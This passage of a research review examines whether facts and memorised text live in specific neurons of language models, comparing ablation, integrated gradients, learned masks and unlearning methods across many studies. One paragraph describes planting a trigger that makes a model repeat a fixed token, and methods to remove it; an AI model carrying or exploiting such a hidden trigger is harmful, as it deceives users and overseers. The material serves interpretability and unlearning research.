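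Both tests cover only feed-forward neurons. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) reports that memorised paragraphs involve several layers and several types of component, and that one attention head in an early layer stands out because it attends mainly to rare tokens. A list of feed-forward neurons may therefore miss part of what a model uses to recite a text.

### Why removing neurons one at a time misleads

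Chang's group also ranked neurons by the effect of zeroing each one alone, a method they called Zero-Out. It took 8.5 hours per passage in Pythia 6.9B, so they left it out for that model because 500 passages would have needed almost half a year on one processor.

Ranking neurons by their individual effects took a lot of computation but didn't produce the best list in either model. In Pythia 2.8B, removing the 0.5% of neurons with the largest effects cut accuracy on the target by 25.9 points, compared with 30.3 for integrated gradients and 53.2 for Hard Concrete. In GPT-2 XL, it cut accuracy by 46.1 points, more than integrated gradients (40.8) but less than Hard Concrete (57.1).

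Neurons' individual effects can suggest the wrong set. Suppose the output is $3ab+2c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the activations of three neurons. If each activation is 1, the output is 5.

| Neuron | Fall when removed alone | Integrated gradients, all three scaled together |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| $b$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 |

Choosing two neurons to remove by their individual effects leads to $a$ and $b$, but removing $b$ has no further effect once $a$ is gone, so the output falls only from 5 to 2. Using the joint scores leads to $c$ and either $a$ or $b$, and removing that pair takes the output to 0. The opposite error occurs with neurons that back each other up. Their individual effects understate their importance, because each looks useless when removed alone.

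Even when neurons don't interact in this way, the effects of removing them one at a time can add up to less than the effect of removing them together. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, the right word's logit is 6 higher than the other's, and three neurons each contribute 2 to that difference. The right word has a probability of 0.998. Removing one neuron lowers this by 0.016, but removing all three lowers it to 0.5. That fall is more than ten times the sum of the three individual falls.

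Chang and colleagues believe that learned masks do better because they adjust many neurons at once, while the other methods consider each neuron individually. This isn't quite right for integrated gradients, because their version scales all the neurons in a layer together. It therefore accounts for interactions within a layer but not between layers, whereas a learned mask can account for both.

### Does the ranking hold in other models?

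Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, tried the same five neuron methods on small four-layer models, some trained on number sequences and others on Wikipedia text. They planted unusual sequences in the training data, so they knew what the models had memorised but not where it was stored.

Their results don't reproduce the earlier ranking. The number model had memorised 35% of the noisy sequences and was 97.0% accurate on ordinary ones. Removing neurons chosen by activation erased all of the memorised sequences and reduced accuracy to 87.4%. Integrated gradients did about as well, leaving 0.6% of the noisy sequences memorised and accuracy at 87.7%, but it took over 5,500 seconds, compared with 0.28 for activation. Hard Concrete left 9.1% of the noisy sequences memorised but kept accuracy higher, at 94.7%. In the Wikipedia model, activation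 and integrated gradients both erased the noisy text completely, and activation did less harm to predictions of other text.

A different kind of planted text taught the Wikipedia model to repeat one fixed token after a trigger, and the model still did so every time, whichever of the five neuron methods was used. BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia and colleagues designed themselves, was the only method in the comparison that removed this behaviour without further training. It learns a mask over individual weights, with a penalty for choosing weights that the model also needs for other text. The penalty serves the same purpose as control prompts in a contrastive activation score. BalancedSubnet erased the behaviour completely but raised perplexity from 63 to 72. The success of a weight-level mask where every neuron-level method failed suggests that whole neurons may sometimes be too coarse a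 unit for this purpose.

### Personal data in a known part of the weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted information on a much larger scale, using details such as the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network, with no overlap. They then continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

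This is closer to normal training than fine-tuning a few vectors on one sentence is. The models were trained on several kinds of text about each person, such as articles, forum posts and question-and-answer pairs, while their training on ordinary text continued. Their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models.

The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the six groups while remembering the other three. They tested three current methods for unlearning, the removal of specific information from a trained model:

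- AlphaEdit edits feed-forward layers that earlier work identified as important for facts.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change.
- SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers unlikely.

They compared these with an "oracle" that received the true location. The oracle could change only the weights assigned to the three groups, and it used a simple method that raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on answers to keep.

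Boglioni and colleagues measured precision with AUROC, which here is the probability that a weight from the right groups shows more sign of targeted change than a weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. They tried several measures of change and reported the best one for each method. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

| Method | Unwanted tokens still correct | Retained tokens still correct | Precision (AUROC) |
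|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

No method that was not given the location scored above 0.516 for any kind of data in either model. SimNPO still suppressed most of the unwanted answers, so a method can stop a model from giving an answer without concentrating its changes on the weights that hold the information.

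We can learn little about knowledge neurons from these scores, however, because the assigned weights are scattered at random. A neuron with 2,000 incoming weights has about 100 assigned to each group, so a method that picks whole neurons would score close to 0.5 even if it picked very influential ones. Boglioni and colleagues checked AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the parts of the model that each one edits, and found no better precision there. They also tried assigning whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorised the data about as well. That version would suit a comparison of activation, integrated gradients and random neurons, but they used scattered weights in the final test.

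### Does knowing the location help?

The oracle's precision score is high by design, because it couldn't change any other weights, so its effect on the model is more informative. The oracle removed the email addresses more completely than SimNPO and did less damage. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5.

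Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the information came back after further training on unrelated people. Email addresses resurfaced least often after the oracle's changes, and the researchers conclude that precise changes are more likely to erase information than to hide it. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO worked as well as the oracle.

The oracle comparison lacks its most important control, which is the same training objective applied to a random 15% of the weights. The oracle differed from the three other methods in its objective as well as its location. Part of its success could come from the objective, or from changing only a limited share of the model. The design also makes the oracle's task easier, because facts about the people to forget and the people to remember are stored in separate weights. In an ordinary model, those weights may overlap.

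Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They planted invented facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either in the main network or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to it. Their score for identifying which of the two held a fact had an AUROC of 0.981. They then tried to remove each of 36 facts by changing either the main network or the adapter. Changing the one that held the fact worked better in only 17 cases, no more often than expected by chance.

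This result is only limited evidence against localisation. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, regardless of where they were. If half of the facts were in each place, as the paired design suggests, the better place to edit would match the fact's location only about half the time. The experiment shows that one place can be easier to change than another, and that this can matter more than where the fact is, but it doesn't show that location is irrelevant when a researcher chooses among similar neurons.

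In another experiment, Qian and colleagues did choose among similar units, and they included random selection. They used two unlearning methods to change about six million weights in feed-forward networks, selecting the output vectors to change in several ways. They scored each result by how much the model forgot minus the damage to everything else. Their own selection method beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007 points. It beat selection by their storage score by 0.033 and 0.162, and selection by activation by 0.041 and 0.155. Random selection therefore did better than selection by storage score or by activation. The researchers treat their own method's margins as descriptive because its results came from a separate evaluation, but this doesn't affect the order of the other methods.

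Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also ran controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, and they reject the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge. The oracle result remains the best evidence for that assumption, and comparing it with a random control of the same size would show how strong that evidence is.

### Is planted information stored like ordinary knowledge?

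An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the researchers chose where the information would go. Normal training can change any of the model's weights, including those in attention, and tends to build on what the model has already learned. A method that finds a sentence deliberately stored in 37 random neurons might therefore still fail to find a fact learned in normal training, such as the capital of Ireland.

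In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) provide evidence that the kind of text matters. They trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories. In one version, they repeated 100 of the stories 128 times so that the model memorised them. In the other, they added strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated those instead. They did not restrict where the models stored the text during training, then searched for the responsible neurons and removed them.

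Integrated gradients worked well on the random strings, erasing them with little harm to the model's predictions of new stories. It erased the repeated stories less well and did more harm. A pruning method performed poorly on both kinds of text and also did more harm when removing the stories. This is probably because a repeated story has a lot in common with other stories, so the model can store much of it by reusing neurons that handle ordinary characters, events and grammar. Removing those neurons harms its predictions of other stories too. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that gradient descent favors such shared solutions in a simple linear network, although the proof doesn't establish how often this happens in a transformer.

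Tests with strange planted text therefore probably overstate how well the methods work on ordinary text. The problem is smaller in the test by Chang and colleagues because the definitions they planted are normal English. But a known fact like Ireland's capital appears in thousands of different sentences, so it has had far more opportunity to become stored in parts of the model that also process other text. Chang and colleagues distinguish reciting a passage word for word from knowing a fact that can be expressed in many ways.

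A detail from *LACUNA* also supports the objection. Boglioni and colleagues first tried assigning 1% or 2% of the weights to each group, and neither model memorised the data well enough to use. In the smaller model, 1% is still roughly ten million weights for the details of 200 people, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation. Randomly scattered weights may be a poor place to learn these details, and unrestricted training would probably have stored them elsewhere.

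Some evidence suggests that results from the planting test also apply to ordinary models. Chang's group found that the methods ranked in broadly the same order for planted sentences as for passages that models had memorised on their own, with learned masks first, activation last among the five and random selection far behind. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched two ordinary models for vectors whose associated words pointed to a single concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, as in *LACUNA*, but directly ablating them removed the related knowledge. So some knowledge from ordinary training depends on a few identifiable vectors, at least for concepts that the researchers could recognise in this way.

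Forcing information into a known place during training also causes problems. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained only one set of neurons on repeated stories and only the remaining neurons on all other stories. The location was known exactly, but removing the first set still made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Both sets had been active throughout training, so the second set had learned to rely on the output of the first. The model also learned more slowly than a normal one, because most of its neurons couldn't learn from the repeated stories.

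Their alternative is to let most neurons learn from every document and reserve the rest as "sinks". Each document switches on its own fixed selection of sinks. In the small experiment, 30% of the feed-forward neurons were sinks, and each story used 30% of those. The shared neurons learn what the stories have in common, while details of a repeated story tend to collect in its sinks, where other stories seldom overwrite them.

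Removing the sinks left the model about as good at predicting new stories as a normally trained one. It raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of the level in a model that had never memorised them, so the shared neurons still held part of the text. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. It requires labels that identify copies of the same document, and it still worked when about 10% of the labels were wrong, but not when half were.

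Such a model would be a more realistic test of knowledge-neuron methods than one with a sentence planted after training, because its memories form during ordinary training. Researchers also know in advance which neurons should hold much of each memory. They could run activation, integrated gradients and learned masks on a repeated story, count how many of the story's sink neurons each method identifies, and compare those counts with the counts for random neurons from the same layers that are equally active on the story.

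## What can removing neurons show about where knowledge is stored?

Removing neurons can show that a model needs them to produce an answer, but not that they store the knowledge behind it. The answer can also disappear if the neurons only pass on information from elsewhere, or if removing them disrupts the rest of the model. A removal that changes nothing is inconclusive too, because the model may have a second copy of the information or make up for the damage.

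Suppose that zeroing four neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.40 to 0.05. To conclude that the model stores the fact in those four neurons and nowhere else, a researcher has to assume that:

1. The probability fell because the model lost what the neurons contribute, not because the zeros misled later layers.
2. The model lost something specific to Ireland's capital, not its general ability to answer questions.
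3. The neurons' own weights link Ireland to Dublin, and don't just relay or let through a link that the model holds elsewhere.
4. No other part of the model also holds the link.

Good controls can rule out misleading zeros and general damage. It is much harder to tell whether a neuron stores a fact or relays it, and removal alone can't show which it does.

### What should replace a neuron's activation?

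Replacing a neuron's activation $h_i$ with a value $c$ changes the layer's output by

$$(c-h_i)\,v_i ,$$

so each choice of $c$ tests the effect of a different change. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the choice matters. They picked attention neurons at random, replaced their activations in several ways, and checked how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B with half of these neurons ablated.

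| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% |
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3% |
| Its mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Its value on random characters | 27.0% |
| Its value on random tokens | 26.1% |
| Its value on unrelated generated text | 17.9% |

The number of ablated neurons is the same in every row below the first, so the 33-point gap between the best and worst replacements comes from the replacement values, not from what the neurons store. Values from unrelated text did the most damage, probably because they give later layers information about the wrong text.

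Replacing activations with zero, the mean or the most common value gave similar results because most attention neurons are centred near zero. These values can differ a lot for other neurons. If a neuron has an activation of 6.0 on every text, setting it to zero removes $6v_i$ from the output, while setting it to its mean changes nothing. Pochinkov and colleagues also found neurons with two common values. If a neuron is usually at either 0 or 4, its mean of 2 may be a value that later layers have hardly ever received.

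Replacing the neuron's activation with its value from a closely matched prompt, such as "The capital of France is", allows a narrower test than setting it to zero. The replacement keeps whatever the neuron does for any question about a capital and changes only what distinguishes Ireland from France, so it better suits a claim about Dublin. However, it also adds evidence for "Paris", which could lower the probability of "Dublin" even if no evidence for "Dublin" was removed. Using the neuron's average activation over prompts about many countries would reduce this problem.

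### Ruling out general damage

Even with a sensible replacement value, removing neurons in one place can disrupt a mechanism in another. Faumi and Sumanathilaka showed this in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), using a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had mapped. GPT-2 is given a text saying that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to continue it with "Mary". It does this mainly through a circuit of 26 attention heads.

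Zeroing 30% of the feed-forward neurons, while leaving every attention head alone, cut accuracy from 94.8% to 17.7%. Choosing between the two names at random would give 50%, so the damaged model systematically chose the wrong name. One of the heads that normally copy the right name now gave that name an attention weight of 0.05 and the wrong name 0.65. The head still worked, but the residual stream it read lacked what the zeroed neurons normally add. Someone who saw only the fall in accuracy might conclude that the neurons contained the mechanism for choosing the name.

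The drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of how much the model lost. Removing 70% of the neurons by the same criterion left accuracy at 42.2%, closer to chance than after the smaller removal. Removing 30% also raised perplexity on simple stories from 11.5 to 74.6, so the damage extended beyond names. The paper is inconsistent about which neurons were removed. According to its methods section, they had the smallest incoming weights, but its explanation of the result refers to the largest neurons. The experiment therefore shows that removing neurons can disable intact attention heads, but not which kind of neuron the heads depend on.

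The scoring rule can also affect how much knowledge a model seems to have lost. Siam and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons they had rated least specific to mathematics from a 7-billion-parameter model. The model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs repeated endlessly or failed to stop. The group counted an answer as correct if it appeared before the repetition started. A rule that required a properly finished answer would have given a score near zero, although the model could evidently still do much of the mathematics.

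A double dissociation is a strong control for experiments that remove neurons. It requires two sets of neurons and two tasks, where removing set A harms task 1 much more than task 2, and removing set B does the opposite. The first result alone, a single dissociation, could arise because task 1 is harder and fails first under any damage, but that can't explain why removing set B harms task 2 more.

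Siam and colleagues found that removing the 10% of neurons most specific to mathematics destroyed the model's performance in mathematics but left its answers to reading questions and its conversations relatively stable. Removing the least specific neurons harmed those other tasks most. These results make it less likely that the collapse in mathematics was only general damage. However, the comparison is uneven because the group scored mathematics by correct answers and the other tasks by similarity to the intact model's output. The experiment also involved a broad skill and more than 50,000 neurons, which is very different from one fact and four neurons.

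For single facts, the equivalent test would remove the Dublin neurons and check the model's answers about both Ireland and France, then do the same with the Paris neurons. Yona's group ran a similar experiment on neurons for famous people, but reversed the neurons' activations instead of removing them.

### Storing a fact or passing it on

A neuron can have a large and fairly specific effect on an answer without storing that answer. For example, a neuron might become active whenever a sentence could continue with a capital city, and add 2 to the score of every capital. The table illustrates this with an invented three-word vocabulary and the prompt "The capital of Ireland is".

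| Next word | Score with the neuron | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 5 | 3 |
| beautiful | 4 | 4 |
| Paris | 3 | 1 |

Removing the neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.67 to 0.26, and the model now continues with "beautiful". But "Dublin" still scores 2 more than "Paris", so the model still links Ireland to Dublin. A change in the score of "Dublin" relative to other capitals is therefore better evidence of whether the model has lost the fact than a change in the probability of "Dublin".

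Peter Balogh argues in *Darkness Visible* that the knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small work somewhat like this. Balogh used ordinary Wikipedia text to identify 27 of the layer's 3,072 feed-forward neurons as ones that seemed to regulate predictions in general. Some push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and", some suppress unsuitable words, and others respond to sentence structure.

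Balogh then used integrated gradients to find the top 20 neurons in this layer for each of 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Neurons that store separate facts shouldn't recur across so many prompts. In BERT, by contrast, Dai's group found almost no overlap between facts of different relations.

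Removing the top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 points, and the effect was fairly consistent. The probability rose on 17 prompts, fell on one and barely changed on two. Balogh concludes that these neurons suppress the right answer, and that integrated gradients wrongly identified them as storing it because they influence it.

The rise is puzzling because, if Balogh scored neurons one at a time, zeroing any single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. Zeroing 20 such neurons together could raise it only if their effects offset one another in an unusual way. This seems unlikely on 17 of 20 prompts, since only a rescaling step, the output matrix and the softmax come after this layer.

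A simpler explanation is that the list ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, which would put neurons with large negative scores near the top. Dai's thresholds exclude negative scores, so many of the 20 wouldn't then count as knowledge neurons by the original method. The paper doesn't specify which ranking it used. Another possible explanation is that the scores came from scaling the whole layer together, since such scores needn't match the effect of removing only part of the layer. Until the ranking and scoring methods are clear, the experiment is weak evidence about the neurons that Dai's method would have selected.

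Other results in the paper don't depend on the ranking. Given a sentence about where astronauts landed in 1969, GPT-2's residual stream already predicted "moon" before the last feed-forward network, and 10 of 12 prompts followed a similar pattern. On ordinary text, according to a decoder trained to read predictions at each depth, the right word first became the top prediction at the last layer for only 3.0% of tokens. A layer can't be the only store of an answer that its input already contains. It would be useful to check the input of any supposed knowledge neuron in the same way, because a neuron that stores a fact has to add something its input lacked.

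The evidence that attention supplies these facts instead is weaker. Ablating attention in the last layer lowered the answer's probability by only 1.4 points. For five pairs of countries, Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to the other's. This never transferred the capital, but five pairs are too few to support a general conclusion.

The study covers one layer of one small model. Facts are least expected in that layer because hardly any processing comes after it. Balogh found no comparable group of neurons in the eleven earlier layers. The results are a good reason to suspect that some influential neurons regulate answers without storing them, but they don't show that knowledge neurons in general work this way.

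### When removing influential neurons helps

Removing neurons has also raised accuracy in models other than GPT-2. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, improved several models by deleting neurons with high integrated-gradients scores. For each task, they scored the neurons on ten examples and tried removing different shares of the top-scoring neurons from one layer at a time. They kept the layer and share that worked best on those examples, then tested the model on new questions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.7% on MMLU, and from 70.5% to 78.1% on yes-or-no questions about short passages.

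These gains are consistent with positive scores, because Ali and colleagues scored each neuron by its support for the model's preferred answer, right or wrong. A neuron that favours option A regardless of the question gets a high score whenever the model picks A, and removing it lets the answer depend on other information. The model must already have had that information, since deleting neurons can't add any. So neither a wrong answer nor a fall in accuracy after removal shows that a fact is missing from the model.

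The improvement on new questions is fairly convincing, but the random control is less convincing. On the three newer models, removing random neurons left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places in 12 of 18 comparisons. This is surprising if even 5% of a layer was removed, the smallest share in the search. A fair control would also search for the best layer and share using random sets, because trying roughly 250 combinations on ten examples could produce a good result by chance.

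### When removal changes nothing

A model can still give an answer after losing neurons that store it. One reason is duplication, as in the earlier example of two neurons that are each enough to produce the answer. Chen and colleagues searched for such pairs in four models, including BERT and GPT-2, and called them degenerate knowledge neurons. The term comes from biology, where different parts can do the same job while also having other jobs.

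Researchers started with the knowledge neurons for a fact, suppressed each one alone, and kept those whose loss hardly lowered the probability of the answer. They then suppressed these neurons in pairs and called a pair degenerate if the probability fell by more than a set amount. Such pairs appeared in models trained mainly on one language as well as in multilingual ones, so they aren't just separate copies of a fact for each language.

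The search can miss duplicates. If three neurons each hold the fact, removing any two leaves the third, so no pair meets the definition. The search can also find pairs that aren't duplicates. If two neurons each supply half of the lead for "Dublin", removing one may hardly change the word's probability while removing both lowers it sharply, as in the earlier example of three neurons that share a lead. The pair could then look degenerate, although neither neuron is a backup for the other. Measuring scores instead of probabilities would distinguish the two cases, because removing one of these neurons would halve the lead, while removing one of two true backups would hardly change it.

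Chen and colleagues also used degenerate neurons to judge whether statements were true, which they take as evidence that the neurons help the model master facts. They selected neurons that were degenerate for many facts of one type, such as capitals, and called a new statement of that type true if these neurons were active enough. If neurons can be used to classify facts they weren't selected on, they are unlikely to store only a single fact each. The method's F1 scores, which combine the share of true statements found with the share of "true" verdicts that were right, ranged from 0.415 to 0.669. If the test contained equal numbers of true and false statements, as its description suggests, calling every statement true would have scored 0.667.

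Self-repair is a different process, in which other parts of the model change their behaviour in response to the damage. In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when the main heads fail. They normally add only 0.43 to the right name's lead, compared with 3.58 from the main heads. Other heads lower the lead by 2.09, but they may lower it less when the main signal weakens, which recovers part of the loss. Faumi and Sumanathilaka saw signs of compensation in a second task, where GPT-2 has to name a year later than the one given. After they removed some attention heads, a surviving head had a larger causal effect.

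Pochinkov and colleagues note that this kind of redundancy occurs even in transformers trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off units during training.

The rescaling steps between layers can also restore part of a lost signal, even if no other neuron reacts, because they divide the residual stream by roughly its length. Suppose the stream has 6 units in the direction of "Dublin", 3 of them from one neuron, and 8 units at right angles to that direction. Its length is 10, so the "Dublin" part is 0.60 after rescaling. Without the neuron, the "Dublin" part is 3 and the length is about 8.5, which gives 0.35 instead of the 0.30 expected from halving the signal.

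A researcher can measure how much the rest of the model compensates for a removed neuron by comparing the neuron's direct contribution to the answer's score with the total fall in that score after ablation. If the neuron adds 2.0 directly but the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5. Freezing all later layers at their original activations would prevent this compensation, so the score would fall by the full 2.0. Without this step, a removal test may miss a neuron that normally contributes most of the answer's score.

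### Why keeping only the selected neurons often fails

Retention tests, which keep only the selected neurons, avoid the problem of backups because they remove the backups too. But a positive result means little without a random baseline. In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) fine-tuned three small models on three language tasks, then zeroed every feed-forward neuron except the one with the highest integrated-gradients score. The models gave the same prediction as before in 65% to 89% of cases.

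Keeping a single random neuron preserved predictions about as well as keeping the selected one. On a fact-checking task, OPT-125m kept 88.0% of its predictions with the selected neuron and 87.0% with a random one. Yu and colleagues infer that much of the models' knowledge lies outside the feed-forward neurons. That may be right, since attention stayed intact, but these percentages measure agreement with the original model, not accuracy. If the intact and reduced models both gave the same answer to most questions, they would often agree even if the reduced model had kept no knowledge.

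Removing neurons from the same model showed that the highest-scoring ones mattered, which the retention test hadn't detected. OPT-125m kept 67.8% of its fact-checking predictions after losing its 100 highest-scoring neurons, compared with 99.9% after losing 100 random ones. In Pythia-410m, the figures were 99.8% and 99.9%, so the method didn't find important neurons in every model.

When a retention test fails, the selected neurons may still store the information but no longer receive the input they need. Suppose a kept neuron's match $x \cdot k_i$ is normally 5, and 4 of that comes from earlier neurons. If the researcher removes those earlier neurons, the match falls to 1 and the kept neuron barely activates, even though its weights are unchanged. The protein experiment is an extreme case, because key neurons can't affect the output of attention without value neurons.

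To make models cheaper to run, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ing Through the Drift*, kept a much larger share, the 30% of feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were most active on the prompt, with more kept in sensitive layers. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 66.6% to 34.1%, which preserves only 22% of the model's advantage over guessing. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday description, the model preserved 73% of its advantage. Exam knowledge may depend on more neurons than everyday plausibility does, or MMLU may just be harder.

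They also found that when the model kept only the half of the neurons chosen at the start of a text, it became incoherent once the topic changed. Choosing the neurons again brought its text closer to that of the full model. So a neuron that isn't chosen for one passage may still be essential for knowledge that the passage didn't require.

A retention test leaves the selected neurons unchanged and replaces the values of the others. Using typical values, as Pomerants and colleagues did in protein models, is less destructive than using zeros. Starting with one layer and leaving the rest of the network intact would also limit the damage, because the selected neurons would still receive normal input.

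### Restoring activations and retraining

Restoration asks whether the selected neurons can bring back an answer in a network that otherwise works normally. A researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, for example with "Ireland" replaced by a meaningless name. During a second run on the altered prompt, the researcher sets the selected neurons to their activations from the original. The share of the answer that returns is

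$$R=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{altered}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 on the original prompt, 0.02 on the altered one and 0.21 after restoration, then $R$ is 0.5. Restoration is a fairer test of sufficiency than switching off the rest of the model, but it still can't show whether the restored neurons store the fact or relay it. If layer 5 retrieves "Dublin" and layer 9 passes it on, restoring either can bring the answer back.

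Yu and colleagues describe a related dispute. Kevin Meng's group used restoration to argue that feed-forward networks in the middle layers are crucial for recalling facts. Peter Hase's group replied that the places this method identifies often aren't where editing the weights changes the fact most effectively.

Tracing the order in which layers act helps locate where the answer is stored. Suppose we restore the neurons in layer 5 while holding those in layer 9 at their values from the altered prompt. If the answer no longer returns, the information travels through layer 9. If "Dublin" is also readable after layer 5 but not before it, layer 5 is the better candidate for storage. Even then, the method finds where the model first retrieves the answer, and several components may produce it together.

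Retraining after removal tests whether the information is gone. If a fact comes back after training on unrelated text, as some personal details did in the experiment by Boglioni's group, the model must still have held much of it. Training on the fact itself is harder to interpret, because the model may learn it again. A useful comparison would be how quickly a similar model that never knew the fact learns it.

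Siam and colleagues retrained their models after removing up to 35% of the neurons. With 35% removed, retraining raised the larger programming model's accuracy from 43.3% to 68.3% (originally 85.4%) and the larger mathematics model's from 57.9% to 73.8% (originally 94.5%). Both were retrained on thousands of new examples of the same kind of task, so the recovery could be new learning. The group reports retraining only for models that had lost their least task-specific neurons. If a model recovered just as quickly after losing its most task-specific neurons, it would be hard to argue that the skill was stored only in those neurons.

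### An audit of "hallucination neurons"

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied several stricter checks to another group's 2025 claim that a tiny set of feed-forward neurons detects and controls hallucination. Hallucinations are false answers that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 348,160 feed-forward neurons, and MedGemma, a related medical model.

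To find the neurons, the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups from neuron activity. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of every weight, reduced most weights to zero, and the researchers counted the neurons with nonzero weights as hallucination neurons. In Gemma, nine neurons were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.811 on general trivia, and eight reached 0.974 on biomedical questions. Four neurons reached only 0.628 on a set of web searches.

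Their five checks were:

- whether other neurons carry nearly the same signal
- whether resampling the training data gives the same selection
- whether a different penalty ranks the same neurons highest
- whether ablating them does more than ablating random neurons from the same layers
- whether other datasets and models lead to the same neurons

The table gives Gemma's results for the first three. The trivia column comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

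| | Trivia | Biomedical | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also ranked highest with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons that the two selections share, divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. For two selections of ten neurons each, an overlap of 0.47 means that they share about six.

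The L1 penalty explains much of this instability. If two neurons carry the same signal and the classifier needs a total weight of 1, the L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or the two share it equally. The choice is arbitrary, and a small change in the data can reverse it. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it is 1 if one neuron gets all the weight but only 0.5 if the two share it equally. It therefore spreads the weight over similar neurons, and each one drops in the ranking. The disagreement between the penalties is largely another result of the correlations, so it isn't independent evidence against the selected neurons.

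The causal result is weaker than the paper suggests. Zeroing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but zeroing random neurons caused more than half as large a fall, to 48.2%. The researchers describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but they compared the ablated model only with the intact one. They report no test of the one-point difference between zeroing trivia neurons and zeroing random ones. In MedGemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points, while zeroing random neurons raised it by 1.8, so an effect of about one point could easily be noise.

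The direction of the effect is also odd, because if these neurons caused hallucinations, removing them should have made the answers more accurate. The researchers kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so the set may include some whose activity predicts right answers. They also didn't check whether removing the neurons harmed other abilities, which they call the most important remaining test.

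The selections from the trivia and biomedical datasets shared four neurons, far more than chance would give, but no neuron appeared in the selections from all three datasets. Classifiers trained on one dataset still worked to some extent on the others, with AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.868, even between two datasets whose selections had no neurons in common. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and each selection includes a few of them. Cavus and colleagues propose ablating unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If that did as much damage as ablating the selected neurons, there would be no particular reason to think the model represents the behaviour in the selected ones.

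## Do the selected neurons hold facts or word associations?

For most neurons that integrated gradients selects, the evidence fits word associations better than whole facts, though no experiment has ruled facts out. The method finds neurons for grammar as readily as neurons for facts, and it often selects different neurons when the same question is worded differently. Many researchers have tried to settle the matter by editing the neurons, but edits can work in so many parts of a model that their success or failure reveals little about what a neuron held before.

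### What would count as holding a fact?

Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is". If it only reflects how often "Dublin" appears near "Ireland" in the training text, it should also favour "Dublin" after "The second-largest city in Ireland is", where the right answer is Cork. A neuron that holds the fact should meet stricter conditions:

- It matters for every wording of the question, including wordings with synonyms.
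- It matters for the reversed question, "Dublin is the capital of".
- Changing it changes the model's answer, not just the probabilities.
- Changing it leaves other capitals and other facts about Ireland alone.

A neuron that fails one of these tests may still hold the fact. A model could store "Dublin" under "Ireland" and "Ireland" under "Dublin" in separate places, so a neuron might hold the fact in only one direction. Other copies of the fact in the model could also preserve the answer.

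### Two neurons for grammar

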